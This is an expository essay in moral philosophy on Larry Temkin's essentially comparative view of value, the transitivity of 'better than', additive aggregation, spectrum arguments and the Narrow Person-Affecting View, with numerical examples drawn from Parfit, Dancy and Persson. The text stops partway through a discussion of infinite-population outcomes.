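# Essentially comparative value and the rejection of additive aggregation

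## What a ranking of outcomes assumes

In moral philosophy, value is essentially comparative if how good an outcome is can change with the alternatives to it. The American philosopher Larry Temkin developed this idea over several decades, alongside the claim that many small benefits or harms do not always add up to outweigh a large one. Either idea can lead a careful person to judge that A is better than B and B is better than C, but that A is not better than C. Economists and most philosophers have treated that combination of judgments as a plain mistake, and much of rational choice theory assumes that it is one.

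In this debate, an outcome is a whole state of affairs that could come about, including who exists and how well their lives go. A government choosing between two health budgets is choosing between outcomes, and so is a couple deciding whether to have a child.

### Better, all things considered

Outcomes can be good in many respects. Temkin calls these respects ideals, and counts well-being, equality, justice and freedom among them. They often conflict. In a 2022 interview on the podcast Then Do Better, Temkin described VillageReach, a charity that brings medical care to remote communities, mostly in Africa. The same money would save more lives in a city hospital, where one doctor can reach hundreds of thousands of people, but the village outcome is fairer, since a child born far from any clinic then gets something closer to an equal chance. Ranking the two outcomes all things considered means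 weighing each of these factors to reach a single verdict.

Temkin (2014), in *Rethinking the Good – A Small Taste*, defines A as better than B, all things considered, when there is most reason, from an impartial perspective, to rank A as more desirable, taking full account of every factor relevant to comparing the two. This definition leaves open whether the same factors are relevant to every comparison, and much of the later dispute depends on whether they are.

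Some philosophers doubt that one state of affairs can be simply better than another, as opposed to better for someone. Kraut (2012), in a review of Temkin's *Rethinking the Good*, mentions this doubt and sets it aside, although he has written a book against absolute goodness. Handfield, in *Rational choice and the transitivity of betterness*, invites readers who share the doubt to read "better" as "all things considered, better for me", and his arguments about transitivity still apply on that reading.

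Ranking outcomes differs from saying what anyone ought to do. As Kraut explains, if one outcome is better than another, an impartial observer should hope for it, but whether a particular person should bring it about depends partly on that person's ties to the people affected. A father who pulls his own daughter from a fire instead of two strangers may have done nothing wrong, even if the outcome with two survivors would have been better. Consequentialists deny that both can be true, because they hold that one ought always to bring about the best outcome.

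The distinction matters for Temkin's argument because a person's choices can be cyclical even when the ranking of outcomes is not. In *Vaulting Intuition*, Voorhoeve (2013) discusses a rescuer who can help only one of three groups: one young person with a terminal illness, ten thousand people with a considerable impairment, or several billion with a very slight one. Offered two groups at a time, the rescuer might choose the ten thousand over the one, the billions over the ten thousand, and the one over the billions. Temkin takes such choices to reflect which outcomes are better. The philosopher Frances Kamm suggests that the rescuer might make the last choice because it would be disrespectful to pass over someone facing death for the sake of trivial cures. If Kamm is right, the rescuer saves the one person without judging that outcome to be better, so the choice does not show which outcome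 is better.

### Transitivity, cycles, completeness and addition

Transitivity is the principle that if A is better than B, which is better than C, A must also be better than C. If saving five lives is better than saving three, and saving three is better than saving one, then saving five is better than saving one. Temkin calls a relation nontransitive if the principle either does not always hold or does not apply across the comparisons in question.

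A cycle is a chain of judgments that returns to its start: A is better than B, B than C, and C than A. Transitivity fails even without a cycle if the first two judgments hold and A is merely not better than C. In Temkin's own example, installing a fireplace in his den for $800 seemed better than having none, and a double-sided one that would also warm his study, for $1,100, seemed better than the single one. But having none seemed better than spending $1,100 on something he would seldom use. Kraut, who relates the story, suspects that Temkin merely lacked information, such as how much pleasure each fireplace would bring. The example illustrates a cycle but is weak evidence that the values themselves were cyclical.

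Completeness is the principle that for any two outcomes, either one is better or they are exactly equally good. It holds for two sums of money, but seems less secure for, say, a life as a composer and a life as a surgeon. Someone may find neither life better, and still find neither better when the surgeon's salary is raised slightly. If the two lives had been exactly equally good, any improvement to one would have made it better than the other. Philosophers call such options incommensurable.

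Philosophers disagree about whether completeness holds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, many hold that rationality does not require it, since rationality governs the judgments a person has and does not demand a judgment about every pair. Most decision theorists require only that a person could fill the gaps without violating other requirements such as transitivity. *A Dominance Argument Against Incompleteness* (2024) relies on the seemingly modest principle that one lottery can be better than another only if some possible outcome of the first is better than some possible outcome of the second. This principle makes incommensurable outcomes hard to reconcile with other plausible views about risk. Incompleteness also offers a rival explanation of Temkin's cases. Handfield proposes that the betterness relation may leave some of the outcomes unranked where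 Temkin sees a possible circle.

Additive aggregation means judging an outcome by summing the sizes of its benefits and harms, however they are distributed, whether over one person or a million. The size of a pain is its intensity multiplied by its duration. Two years at intensity 10 come to 20 units and six years at intensity 9 come to 54, so the longer, slightly milder pain is worse by this measure.

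### What depends on transitivity

If A's score exceeds B's, and B's exceeds C's, then A's exceeds C's, because "greater than" is transitive among numbers. No set of scores can represent a cycle, because A's score would have to be greater than itself. Voorhoeve accordingly calls transitivity a necessary condition for giving each alternative a precise numerical value. On a finite list, transitivity and completeness are together sufficient, provided that "at least as good as" is also transitive. One can then score each outcome by counting how many on the list it is at least as good as, and the scores will match the ranking.

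The textbook *Welfare Economics and Social Choice Theory* explains that asking people whether they prefer a banana to an apple will yield a numerical measure of their tastes, but never one with well-defined units and a zero. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 show only which option comes first, second and third. Additive aggregation needs real units, so a person's ranking of outcomes does not provide values that can be added.

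Expected utility theory, the standard account of rational choice under risk, supplies a richer scale than a ranking. It multiplies the value of each possible result by its probability and adds the products. An even chance of getting an outcome worth 10 or one worth nothing is therefore worth 5, which is better than a certain 4. The theory derives its numbers from axioms about preference, including transitivity. Temkin concludes that anyone who rejects transitivity must reject or substantially revise expected utility theory, and with it game theory, decision theory and much of modern economics.

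Transitivity also guarantees that among finitely many options at least one is not worse than any other. Start with any option on the list. If nothing is better, stop; otherwise move to something better and repeat. On a finite list one must eventually either stop or come back to an option already left behind. Coming back is impossible, since by transitivity that option would then be better than itself. So the search ends at an option that no other beats. (An endless list carries no such promise: if every option is slightly better than the one before, each is worse than another, and transitivity holds throughout.)

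The proof requires only that the ranking have no cycles, which is a weaker condition than transitivity. A ranking can violate transitivity and still leave an option that no other beats. But if A is better than B, B than C, and C than A, a rule against choosing anything worse than an available alternative forbids all three. Voorhoeve rules out cycles because they can leave us with no permissible choice.

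Temkin puts more weight on everyday reasoning. A buyer choosing among seven cars can test-drive two, discard the worse, compare the other with the next car, and find a winner after six comparisons. This method is sound only if no discarded car would have beaten the winner. If three cars form a cycle, the result depends on the order of the test drives. C wins if the buyer compares A with B first, but A wins if the buyer compares B with C first. Voorhoeve thinks Temkin overrates the convenience of this method, but it explains why people rely on transitivity without noticing. Someone with cyclical preferences may also be vulnerable to a money pump, paying for a series of trades that each seem like an improvement but ending up with the option they started with.

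### From Parfit's puzzles to *Rethinking the Good*

The modern debate grew out of population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit, Temkin's teacher, set out what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, the claim that for any population of at least ten billion people with very good lives, some far larger population would be better, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Most people find this very hard to accept. A related puzzle, the Mere Addition Paradox, compares three outcomes.

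Rendall's *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons* describes the puzzle with continents. In A, ten billion people live on one continent, all equally well off. A+ adds a second continent, unknown to the first, with another ten billion people who are worse off but have lives worth living. In B, the same twenty billion people are all equally well off, at a level below that of A; compared with A+, the first continent has lost less than the second has gained. A+ does not seem worse than A, since it only adds lives worth living. B seems better than A+, yet A seems better than B. If A is better than B and B is better than A+, then by transitivity A is better than A+, which contradicts the first judgment. Parfit inferred that we must reject one of these judgments.

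In 1977 Temkin, then a graduate student, wondered whether to reject transitivity instead. He told Then Do Better that he took the idea to Thomas Nagel, T. M. Scanlon and Parfit, and all three rejected it. Nagel said he would not understand what someone meant by such a claim, Scanlon thought transitivity was true by definition, and Parfit said the idea could not be right. Temkin put it aside until some of his students revived his interest. His first article on it, *Intransitivity and the mere addition paradox* (Temkin 1987), argued that a radical conclusion about "better than" seems to follow from Parfit's assumptions.

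Parfit's three judgments violate transitivity without forming a cycle, because they require only that A+ be no worse than A. *Normative Conditional Reasoning as a Fragment of HOL* (2023) confirms this with a computer check, which found the judgments inconsistent if the betterness relation is transitive and complete, but consistent if it only has to be free of cycles. The judgments do form a cycle for someone who thinks A+ is better than A, but many people hesitate to say that it is.

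Stuart Rachels found a cycle that doesn't depend on adding new people. His 1993 argument was the first spectrum argument, which links two very different cases by many small steps, and Temkin calls it the strongest challenge to transitivity up to that time. Carlson quotes the series in *Intransitivity without Zeno's Paradox*. It begins with one year of excruciating agony, followed by 100 years of slightly less intense pain, then 10,000 years of slightly milder pain, and so on to 10<sup>50</sup> years of mild pain. Each pain seems better than the next, yet the last seems better than the first. Rachels (1998) published the argument with a supporting principle, that pains enormously different in intensity differ in kind, and noted that Temkin's similar arguments drew on earlier drafts of the paper. Temkin's version, *A Continuum Argument for Intransitivity*, had appeared in 1996. His book *Rethinking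 the Good* (2012) devotes at least half of its six hundred pages to spectrum arguments.

### Temkin's present position

Temkin's view has changed, and accounts of the debate that rely on the early articles get it wrong. Voorhoeve, in *Heuristics and biases in a purported counter-example*, reports the older position, in which Rachels and Temkin held that people's cyclical preferences about pain are entirely reasonable and that rationality should no longer require preferences to be free of cycles. Temkin now describes his earlier claims as "too strong, and hence misleading". He says he has a set of impossibility arguments, in which several premises are each compelling but cannot all be true.

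In the case of pain, transitivity is inconsistent with three other premises taken together. On what Temkin calls the First Standard View, a slightly milder pain is worse if it lasts much longer. On the Second Standard View, a severe pain of significant duration is worse than a trivial one of virtually any duration. The third premise is the factual claim that a series of small steps can lead from torture to a mosquito bite. Temkin compares himself to a juggler with too many fragile balls, who drops one, snatches it back and drops another. He does not know which premise to reject, and he expects no consensus for years to come.

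He went further in his interview with Then Do Better than in his more careful written statement of 2014. He said there is "very powerful reason" to think that some axioms of expected utility theory are false, and he explained how transitivity could fail. But he did not name a premise that he had settled on rejecting.

Philosophers who accept that these beliefs are inconsistent can still disagree about which to give up. Kagan (2015), in *The Costs of Transitivity*, agrees that the beliefs cannot all be true, but says that Temkin's examples, apart from one involving infinity, mostly leave him with no inclination to deny transitivity. Kraut would sooner give up the idea that transitivity is a necessary truth, since the two Standard Views make much more modest claims.

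Someone who has to rank outcomes starts by scoring each one because, if an outcome's goodness doesn't depend on its alternatives, "better than" is transitive and any cycle must contain an error. The ranker then has to decide which benefits and harms to add together, and to test the resulting judgments for cycles. If there is a cycle, either one of the judgments is mistaken or they rest on different sets of alternatives. If the cycle remains after checking for both, the ranker still has to choose, knowing that every option is worse than some other.

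## Deciding whether an outcome can be scored on its own

Scoring outcomes one at a time makes sense only if each has a goodness of its own, which stays the same whatever the alternatives are. Temkin calls this assumption the Internal Aspects View. It holds that how good an outcome is with respect to an ideal such as equality depends solely on that outcome's internal features, and that its overall goodness depends solely on how well it does on each ideal. On this view, a minister could judge a health budget without looking at a rival budget, by considering how much well-being it would produce and how evenly that well-being would be spread, then weighing these and any other relevant ideals. Temkin represents the minister's verdict as a number, such as 1,013 units of goodness. The minister may not know the number, and there may be no exact number, only a range such as 1,003 to 1,023.

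On the Essentially Comparative View, the factors relevant to an outcome's goodness, or their weight, can change with the alternatives. The budget might have one value with respect to equality when the alternative is to do nothing, and another when the alternative is a rival plan. Temkin allows that it might also have some value considered by itself, but this value would have no special significance in comparisons. As Kraut observes, the view sounds bizarre when stated baldly. Temkin defends it by arguing that people already reason this way about ideals they care about. His examples include the most plausible versions of maximin, which ranks outcomes by how well off their worst-off members are, and the Pareto Principle, which applies to outcomes containing the same people and ranks one higher if it is better for someone and at least as good for everyone else. He also cites utility and the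 Narrow Person-Affecting View, on which what matters is how particular people would fare in each alternative.

### What a single score guarantees

Suppose that A scores 1,013, B scores 900 and C scores 700, and that the better outcome is the one with the higher score. Transitivity then follows from arithmetic. So does the independence of irrelevant alternatives, the principle that how A compares with B does not depend on any third outcome. A is 113 units ahead of B whether or not we include C or any other outcome. Temkin also derives a principle he calls like comparability for equivalents: if A and B are equally good, then however A compares with C, B compares with C in the same way. This holds because equally good outcomes have the same score, so replacing one with the other does not change any comparison.

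Temkin thinks the same points hold for ranges, but they do only if overlapping ranges do not count as equally good. Suppose A's goodness lies between 1,003 and 1,023, B's between 1,010 and 1,030, and C's between 1,025 and 1,045. C is better than A, since its whole range is higher, while B overlaps with both. If overlap made outcomes equally good, B would be exactly as good as both A and C, even though C is better than A. Someone who scores with ranges should therefore treat overlapping outcomes as incommensurable.

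Once the relevant factors can shift between comparisons, all three principles lose their guarantee. Dancy (2005), in *Essentially Comparative Concepts*, illustrates how transitivity can fail with a table of scores on six standards, the last of which applies only when comparing A with C. Adding up his figures gives these totals:

| Outcome | Standards 1 to 5 | Standard 6 | All six |
|---|---|---|---|
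| A | 9 | −2 | 7 |
| B | 6 | does not apply | none |
| C | 2 | 10 | 12 |

A beats B by 9 to 6, and B beats C by 6 to 2. But the sixth standard counts when we compare A with C, and C wins by 12 to 7, so the ranking forms a cycle.

Small changes to the table break the other two principles. If B's total were 9 instead of 6, A and B would be equally good, but B would be better than C and A would be worse than C, so like comparability would fail. Or suppose the sixth standard counted against A whenever C was available, and A's penalty were 4 instead of 2. Then A would be better than B when they were the only options, but worse, with a total of 5 to B's 6, once C was added, even though nothing else about A or B had changed.

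But shifting factors do not have to produce a cycle. If C had scored 3 on the sixth standard instead of 10, A would have stayed ahead of C by 7 to 5, and the ranking would have been transitive.

### When the parts of an outcome interact

The Internal Aspects View does not require an outcome's goodness to be the sum of the goodness of its parts. Temkin allows ideals to interact in complex ways, so that freedom, for instance, might count for more in an equal society than in an unequal one.

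G. E. Moore gave the best-known account of such interactions in his doctrine of organic wholes. In Dancy's numerical version, a crime has a value of −5 and the pain of punishing it also has a value of −5, but their combination creates a good worth +6. The whole is therefore worth −4, which is better than the crime alone, although the values of the two parts add up to −10. The whole is worth −4 whatever we compare it with, so this kind of interaction doesn't threaten transitivity.

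To find a comparative value, one would have to hold an outcome fixed, change only the alternatives, and find its goodness changed. Dancy offers one case he considers reasonable. The explorer Wilfred Thesiger crossed the Empty Quarter, a desert in Arabia, by camel and at great risk. He wrote that making the journey by camel when he could have gone by car would have "turned the venture into a stunt". Whether something is a stunt depends on whether there was an easier way to do it. A defender of the Internal Aspects View could answer that the absence of a usable car was a fact about the world Thesiger travelled through, and so is part of the outcome.

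If Dancy is right about such cases, a single ranking of outcomes by value loses most of its use. It could record how outcomes ranked in past comparisons, but an outcome's rank would not determine how it compares with a new option.

### Equality as a test case

Dancy accepts Thesiger's example but thinks Temkin has failed to show that the main moral ideals are comparative. He is responding to a 1997 essay in which Temkin described someone who does not object to inequality when it arises merely from adding people who have lives worth living and affect no one else, and when the alternative is that those people never exist. The outcome A+ in the Mere Addition Paradox contains this kind of inequality, since it adds a separate, worse-off population to A.

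Dancy finds two different claims in the description. The first is that inequality is not bad if it came about in a certain way. The second is that inequality can count against an outcome relative to some alternatives and not others. The claims are easy to confuse here because A is both the outcome from which A+ arose and the alternative to it.

Whether the inequality in A+ is bad could depend on how A+ came about or on which alternative it is compared with. These two views give different results when A+ is compared with B, in which the same people are all equally well off. Suppose that A+ arose from A by mere addition. If origins are what matter, the inequality is harmless even when the alternative is B, and A+ has only one value, because how it came about doesn't depend on the alternative. If alternatives are what matter, the inequality is harmless relative to A but counts against A+ relative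 to B, so A+ has two values, one relative to each alternative.

Dancy objects that Temkin repeatedly takes evidence that history or personal identity matters as evidence that alternatives matter. To show that maximin is comparative, Temkin imagined a world in which the worse-off groups die of old age and life gets somewhat worse for the group that remains. The worst-off person is now better off than the worst-off person before, but it would be absurd to call this an improvement, even for someone concerned with the worst off. Temkin concluded that a situation's internal features cannot fully reflect maximin. Dancy replies that the example shows only that a snapshot is not enough. If the outcome includes the world's history, we can give it a fixed score that takes account of who died and whose life improved.

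This reply succeeds against the maximin example but is less successful against Temkin's later account of the Narrow Person-Affecting View. In that account, the size of a harm depends on how the same person would have fared in the available alternatives, which a complete history of what did happen would not include. Dancy accepts that a principle of this general kind, which counts people only if they exist in both outcomes, is comparative, but he considers it a peculiar and optional way to understand concern for people.

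He also objects to leaving B without a score on the sixth standard. Suppose that sexual fidelity matters when judging married people but not when judging unmarried people. Someone comparing an unfaithful husband with an unmarried woman should still count his affairs against him, and the natural way to record this is to give her a zero for fidelity. If B likewise gets a zero, the totals in the table become 7 for A, 6 for B and 12 for C, which ranks them C, A, B and removes the cycle. According to Dancy, the word "relevant" obscures the fact that a standard can be irrelevant to evaluating B and still affect how B compares with A, because it affects A's score.

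In *Reply to Persson*, Temkin (2014) maintained that any principle that applies to A and B but not to A and C is essentially comparative in his sense. He cited the Pareto Principle and John Rawls's two principles of justice. Dancy's zero would not help with the Pareto Principle, which ranks pairs of outcomes without scoring either one. But a principle can have limited scope even if the value behind it is not comparative. Total well-being, for example, gives each outcome a fixed score, and it agrees with the Pareto Principle wherever that principle ranks one outcome above another. The principle could therefore be an incomplete statement of a ranking that depends only on each outcome's internal features.

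### Whether "better" is transitive by meaning

Some philosophers think we need not examine ideals one by one, because the word "better" already settles the question. Broome (1993), in *Goodness is reducible to betterness*, calls the transitivity of betterness "a fact of logic" because, for any property F, the relation "Fer than" is necessarily transitive. He thinks "better than" works the same way as "taller than". Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2022), in *The case for comparability*, support the generalisation with an invented word. If John is "glofer" than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we can tell that John is glofer than Fred without knowing what "glof" means.

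The philosopher Michael Huemer derives the transitivity of "better than" from two claims. The first is that "A is better than B" means that A has a higher degree of goodness than B, and the second is that a thing's degree of goodness is a property of that thing alone. The second claim restates the Internal Aspects View, so a defender of the comparative view will reject it. Temkin can reply that the goodness of outcomes may not fit Huemer's concept of goodness.

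Broome's argument avoids this problem because it does not start from degrees of goodness. He thinks goodness reduces to betterness, so calling something good is saying that it is better than some standard. "It is a good thing you remembered the corkscrew" means that it would have been worse if you had forgotten it.

The reduction also bears on an argument in Nebel's *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than* (2018). Nebel constructs spectrum arguments from combinations of good and bad experiences, and uses them to argue that opponents of transitivity must accept that something good is worse than something that isn't good, which he considers impossible. On Broome's account, this would be just another failure of transitivity, because the second thing would be better than the first, and the first better than the standard, but the second would not be better than the standard. Nebel's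 argument therefore has more independent force for someone who, like Huemer, treats goodness as more basic than betterness.

Broome's generalisation faces apparent counterexamples. Temkin defines "larger than" as "heavier or taller than". Suppose Bob is heavier than Ann, Carol is taller than Bob, and Carol has the same height and weight as Ann. Then Bob is larger than Ann and Carol is larger than Bob, but Carol is not larger than Ann. Persson (2014), in *Internal or External Grounds for the Nontransitivity of “Better/Worse than”*, uses a similar example, "yellower or greener than", and concludes that Broome's claim is false.

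These examples are weak. Bosco (2020), in *Defending the transitivity of "better than" in the face of axiological relativity*, points out that Temkin's definition allows each of two people to be larger than the other. If Ann is taller than Bob and Bob is heavier than Ann, each is "larger" than the other, which is not how we use comparatives. Dorr and colleagues discuss "more westerly", which someone could use to say that Tokyo is more westerly than New York, New York more westerly than Istanbul, and Istanbul more westerly than Tokyo. They deny that this is a genuine comparative, because its meaning does not come from combining "westerly" with the usual meaning of "more". The same reply applies to relations built with "or".

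Even so, defending Broome's generalisation does not refute Temkin. Temkin grants that people may use "better" for a relation that is transitive by definition, but he is interested in a different sense, which he calls "reason-involving" because it concerns which outcome there is most reason to rank higher. He argues that whether this relation can form a cycle depends on the structure of the good, which we cannot settle by appeal to the meanings of words.

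Temkin's relation could be nontransitive even if every comparative in the language is transitive, including "more reason", to which Dorr and colleagues extend their logic. The transitivity of "more reason" applies to the strengths of reasons. Suppose the reason for ranking A above B is stronger than the reason for ranking B above A, and the same holds for B and C. Nothing follows about A and C, because the reasons for ranking A above C and C above A are two further reasons. Temkin may have to concede that his relation is not what "better" ordinarily means, but people deciding what to hope for or bring about would still need to know whether it can form a cycle.

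Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that transitivity holds, but they also agree with Temkin that the dispute over it is substantive. They find the case for transitivity far more compelling than the alleged counterexamples. Yet they do not think that everyone who understands the principle must accept it, since Temkin rejects it and seems to understand what he is saying very well. In their view, a claim of logic can still be a substantive claim that competent people dispute.

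### Three baseball teams

Kraut tries to make a cycle of betterness seem natural with an example from baseball. Temkin had noted that a league's first-place team might consistently beat the second, the second beat the third, and the third beat the first. Temkin did not think this made "is a better team" nontransitive, because a league ranks teams by their results against all the other teams.

Kraut imagines a league of only three teams. A always beats B because of its pitching, B always beats C because of its batting, and C always beats A because it uses statistics about past games to plan its strategy. Kraut thinks there is a lot to be said for calling A a better team than B if A always beats B. If one team must receive a prize for merit, then it would be better for the prize to go to A than to B, to B than to C, and to C than to A.

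Kraut uses the example to question how much the phrase "all things considered" guarantees. When we compare only A and B, the standards are the same whichever team we name first, so A and B cannot each be better than the other. With three teams there are three comparisons, and a different standard may matter most in each. Kraut suggests that our confidence in transitivity comes from assuming that the standards must stay the same.

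The example shows that we can understand what a cycle of betterness would be, but it is less convincing as an actual case. The cycle of victories is a cycle of merit only if the result of a match settles which of the two teams is better. Each team always beats one opponent and always loses to the other, so all three have the same record. By the league's usual standard, they are equally good and none has a stronger claim to the prize.

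Kraut also takes the example to favour the Essentially Comparative View, arguing that a team can be good only in comparison with some real or hypothetical team. This does not follow, since Broome agrees that being good is a matter of being better than something but still holds that "better than" is necessarily transitive.

We can compare different pairs by different standards and still be measuring the same thing. Bosco imagines someone who wants to know which of many objects has the greatest volume but has no formula for calculating it. This person can compare two square-based prisms of the same height by the edges of their bases, two objects made of the same material by their weight, and two waterproof objects by how much water they displace. The relevant factors change from pair to pair, but "has a greater volume than" remains transitive because they are all evidence of a single quantity.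 Temkin, however, claims that the factors make an outcome good, whereas weight is only evidence of volume. Someone who notices the standards changing while ranking outcomes therefore has to work out whether the factors are evidence of a constant underlying value or part of what makes the outcomes valuable.

### Persson's cycles without changing factors

Persson accepts the comparative view for some cases, including mere addition, but doubts that it explains spectrum arguments. In a series of pains, intensity and duration seem to be the relevant factors whether we compare neighbouring pains or the two at the ends. Persson suspects that Temkin's only reason for inferring that the factors change is that the judgments appear to form a cycle.

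Persson's own explanation starts from the idea that value depends on underlying properties. Two things cannot differ in value unless they differ in some other way, but they can differ in other ways without differing in value. For example, one pin can press slightly harder than another without hurting more. Suppose it takes two extra units of pressure to produce any difference in pain, and pins X, Y and Z press with one, two and three units. Then X hurts as much as Y, and Y as much as Z, but Z hurts more than X.

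Now suppose that Y's pain is slightly shorter than X's, and Z's is slightly shorter than Y's. Y is better than X because its pain is shorter and no more intense, and Z is better than Y for the same reason. But Z's pain is more intense than X's, and this may outweigh its shorter duration, so Z may not be better than X. Transitivity fails, although we have considered only each pain's own intensity and duration.

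Temkin would welcome this result because it would support his own case against transitivity, but he thinks the argument fails. If X's and Z's features give them different values, then Y's features must give it some value too. That value may equal X's or Z's or neither, but it cannot equal both. Anyone who compares all three pains and sees that X and Z differ can no longer think that Y matches each of them. Either one of the earlier judgments was mistaken, or Y's value changes with the alternative, as the comparative view holds. Temkin adds that the steps in his spectrum arguments are large enough to notice, so those arguments do not depend on imperceptible differences.

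Persson anticipates the suggestion that X and Y differ too slightly for the person to notice. He thinks that pain cannot have unfelt aspects, so if careful attention and the person's behaviour reveal no difference, there is none. He also doubts that feeling all three pains at once would be a better test, since it would divide the person's attention. Parfit, by contrast, believed that someone can mind a pain slightly less without noticing any difference.

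Temkin's argument succeeds if each pain has a single value, since two things equal in value to Y are equal in value to each other. Persson denies that each pain has a single value. He admits that no number can represent how bad Y is, because it would have to equal two different numbers. He needs a relation that depends only on the features of the two things compared, although neither has a degree of goodness of its own. Temkin objects that nobody has worked out such a view and doubts that anyone could do so coherently, though one might try giving each outcome several scores, one for each dimension of value.

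An outcome's goodness might depend only on its own features and still not be measurable on a single scale. The baseball teams suggest that this is at least coherent. Each team keeps its own pitching, batting and methods, and these alone determine who beats whom, yet the results form a cycle. In *Essentially Comparative Value does not Threaten Transitivity*, Handfield accordingly separates two readings of Temkin's view. One denies that an outcome's own features fix how good it is, and the other denies that the features of two outcomes fix how they compare. Temkin's three principles follow from assigning each outcome a single score, which requires more than ignoring the alternatives.

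### Whether comparative value can be objective

In *Intransitivity, Essential Comparativeness, and Objective Value*, Goldman (2020) accepts that "better than" behaves as Temkin's arguments suggest and infers that values are subjective, a conclusion Temkin does not draw. He argues that many subjective states have intransitive orderings, whereas intrinsic objective properties do not. Subjective states can also change without any change in their objects that would explain it, much as goodness, on the comparative view, can change when only the alternatives do.

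However, Goldman's contrast is with intrinsic properties, and comparative value is not supposed to be intrinsic. Which team beats which is objective, and the results can form a cycle. Whether someone is the tallest person in a room is also objective, and it can change when somebody else walks in. The analogy with subjective states is therefore evidence against value that is both objective and intrinsic, but it leaves open whether value could be objective and relational. The argument also depends on "better than" being nontransitive, which Temkin no longer asserts.

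Horta (2014), in *In Defense of the Internal Aspects View*, raises a related worry without giving up transitivity. He thinks Temkin's arguments show that our intuitions are chaotic and inconsistent. This is awkward for a moral realist such as Temkin, because it casts doubt on whether our intuitions track a moral reality independent of our preferences. Such a reality could exist even if our intuitions conflict, but a realist who relies on them needs a reason to trust some over others, and Temkin has not yet found one.

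## Comparing outcomes by what happens to particular people

In 1973 the philosopher Jan Narveson wrote that we are "in favor of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people". If that is right, then to judge how good an outcome is, we need to know not only how well everyone fares, but also who these people are and how they would have fared in the alternatives. Temkin turns the idea into a principle, the Narrow Person-Affecting View, which is his clearest example of an essentially comparative ideal.

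### The Narrow Person-Affecting View

Temkin sorts people by whether their existence depends on the choice. Independently existing people have existed, exist or will exist whatever we choose. Dependently existing people exist in only some of the possible outcomes. On the Narrow Person-Affecting View, we should want independently existing people to be as well off as possible and ignore dependently existing people, except that we should harm them as little as possible.

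In the special sense used here, an outcome harms a dependently existing person only if that person would exist and be better off in another available outcome. The size of the harm depends on how much better off they would be in the available outcome that is best for them. Suppose a couple could have a particular daughter, whose life would be at level 60 if they stayed and at level 90 if they moved. Having her and staying would harm her, by 30 units if we measure the harm by the gap. Having her and moving would not harm her, and neither would having no child. The couple therefore have no reason, for her sake, to have her, but if they do, her interests count as much as anyone else's.

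Parfit had used the same name for a somewhat different view, and later told Temkin that Temkin's version was more plausible.

Three rival views compare outcomes without considering whether the same people exist in each. The Impersonal Total View ranks outcomes by their total well-being, and the Impersonal Average View ranks them by their average. The Wide Person-Affecting View compares how well off people are in each outcome, whether or not they are the same people. On this view, one outcome is better than another if everyone in the first is better off than everyone in the second, even if nobody exists in both.

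### Six outcomes on four planets

Temkin compares the four views using a series of outcomes in which each group contains ten billion people and lives on its own planet. The table gives totals in units of ten billion.

| Outcome | Group A | Added group | Total | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1000 | none | 1000 | 1000 |
| II | 1200 | none | 1200 | 1200 |
| III | 600 | B at 600 | 1200 | 600 |
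| IV | 1100 | C at 800 | 1900 | 950 |
| V | 800 | C at 1100 | 1900 | 950 |
| VI | 800 | D at 1100 | 1900 | 950 |

II is better than I on all four views. In III, the A people lose 400 units each so that the B people can exist. III is better than I on the total view but worse on the other three, and Temkin thinks most people would agree that it is worse.

The average view implausibly ranks IV below I because IV has the lower average, even though everyone in I is better off in IV and the C people have lives well worth living. In a more extreme case of Parfit's, billions of people live in the worst hell imaginable. Adding billions more whose lives are almost as bad would raise the average but would surely not improve the outcome in any respect.

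The Narrow Person-Affecting View gives the following results when we take the outcomes two at a time, as if no others were available:

- **IV and I.** The A people exist in both and are 100 units better off in IV. The C people exist only in IV, so IV does not harm them. IV is better.
- **I and V.** The A people are 200 units worse off in V, and the good lives of the C people do not make up for this. I is better.
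- **IV and V.** The same twenty billion people exist in both. The A people are 300 units better off in IV, and the C people are 300 units better off in V. The outcomes are equally good.

So IV is better than I, and I is better than V, but IV is not better than V. Transitivity fails for "better than". Two more comparisons show that it also fails for "equally good":

- **V and VI.** The A people are at 800 in both. The C people exist only in V and the D people only in VI, and neither outcome harms anyone. The outcomes are equally good.
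- **IV and VI.** The A people are 300 units better off in IV, and nobody else counts. IV is better.

IV is therefore as good as V, and V is as good as VI, but IV is better than VI. This could not happen on the Internal Aspects View, because IV, V and VI each contain one group at 1100 and one at 800, so they would all get the same score if they differ only in who is in each group.

IV and V tie, so the judgments about I, IV and V do not form a full cycle, but a small change to the example produces one. Suppose the C people are at 1200 in V instead of 1100. V is now better than IV, since the C people gain 400 units and the A people lose only 300. I is still better than V, because the A people lose 200 units and the C people still do not count. IV is still better than I, so each of the three outcomes is worse than one of the others.

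### Judging by days and judging by lives

Someone might respond by ranking outcomes without asking who is in them. Temkin argues against this with two imaginary worlds that God could create.

In world W1, one person spends day 1 in Hell and then moves to Heaven forever. Two new people arrive in Hell on day 2, six on day 3, eighteen on day 4, and so on, and each of them also moves to Heaven after one day. In world W2, the same people arrive on the same days, but they spend their first day in Heaven and the rest of eternity in Hell. A day in Heaven is as good as a day in Hell is bad.

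W2 is better when judged day by day. On day 1, the same single person is in Hell in W1 and in Heaven in W2. On every later day, W1 has twice as many people in Hell as in Heaven (eighteen and nine on day 4, for example), and W2 has the reverse. But W1 is better when judged person by person, since everyone in it spends one day in Hell and eternity in Heaven. So it cannot be true both that an outcome is better if it is better at every moment and that it is better if it is better for every person, though each principle seems obvious. Temkin has no doubt that W1 is better.

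The conflict arises only because the worlds never end. If they ended after day 4, the people in W1 would have spent a total of 27 days in Hell and 13 in Heaven, and 18 of the 27 people would have spent all their time in Hell. W2 would then have been better for most of them.

The example also does not show that value is comparative. It is evidence against judging outcomes moment by moment, but every life in W1 is good considered by itself, and every life in W2 is bad. W1 is therefore also better on the Wide Person-Affecting View, and would be even if the two worlds had no inhabitants in common.

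Temkin's next case depends on identity. In outcome O1, an endless series of people live on different planets at different times. The first is at level −1, the second at −2, the third at −3, and so on. All of them would be better off never existing. O2 is similar, but its levels start at −11 and fall. Each person in O1 is ten units better off than the person in the same position in O2. Both impersonal views and the wide view support ranking O1 at least as high as O2.

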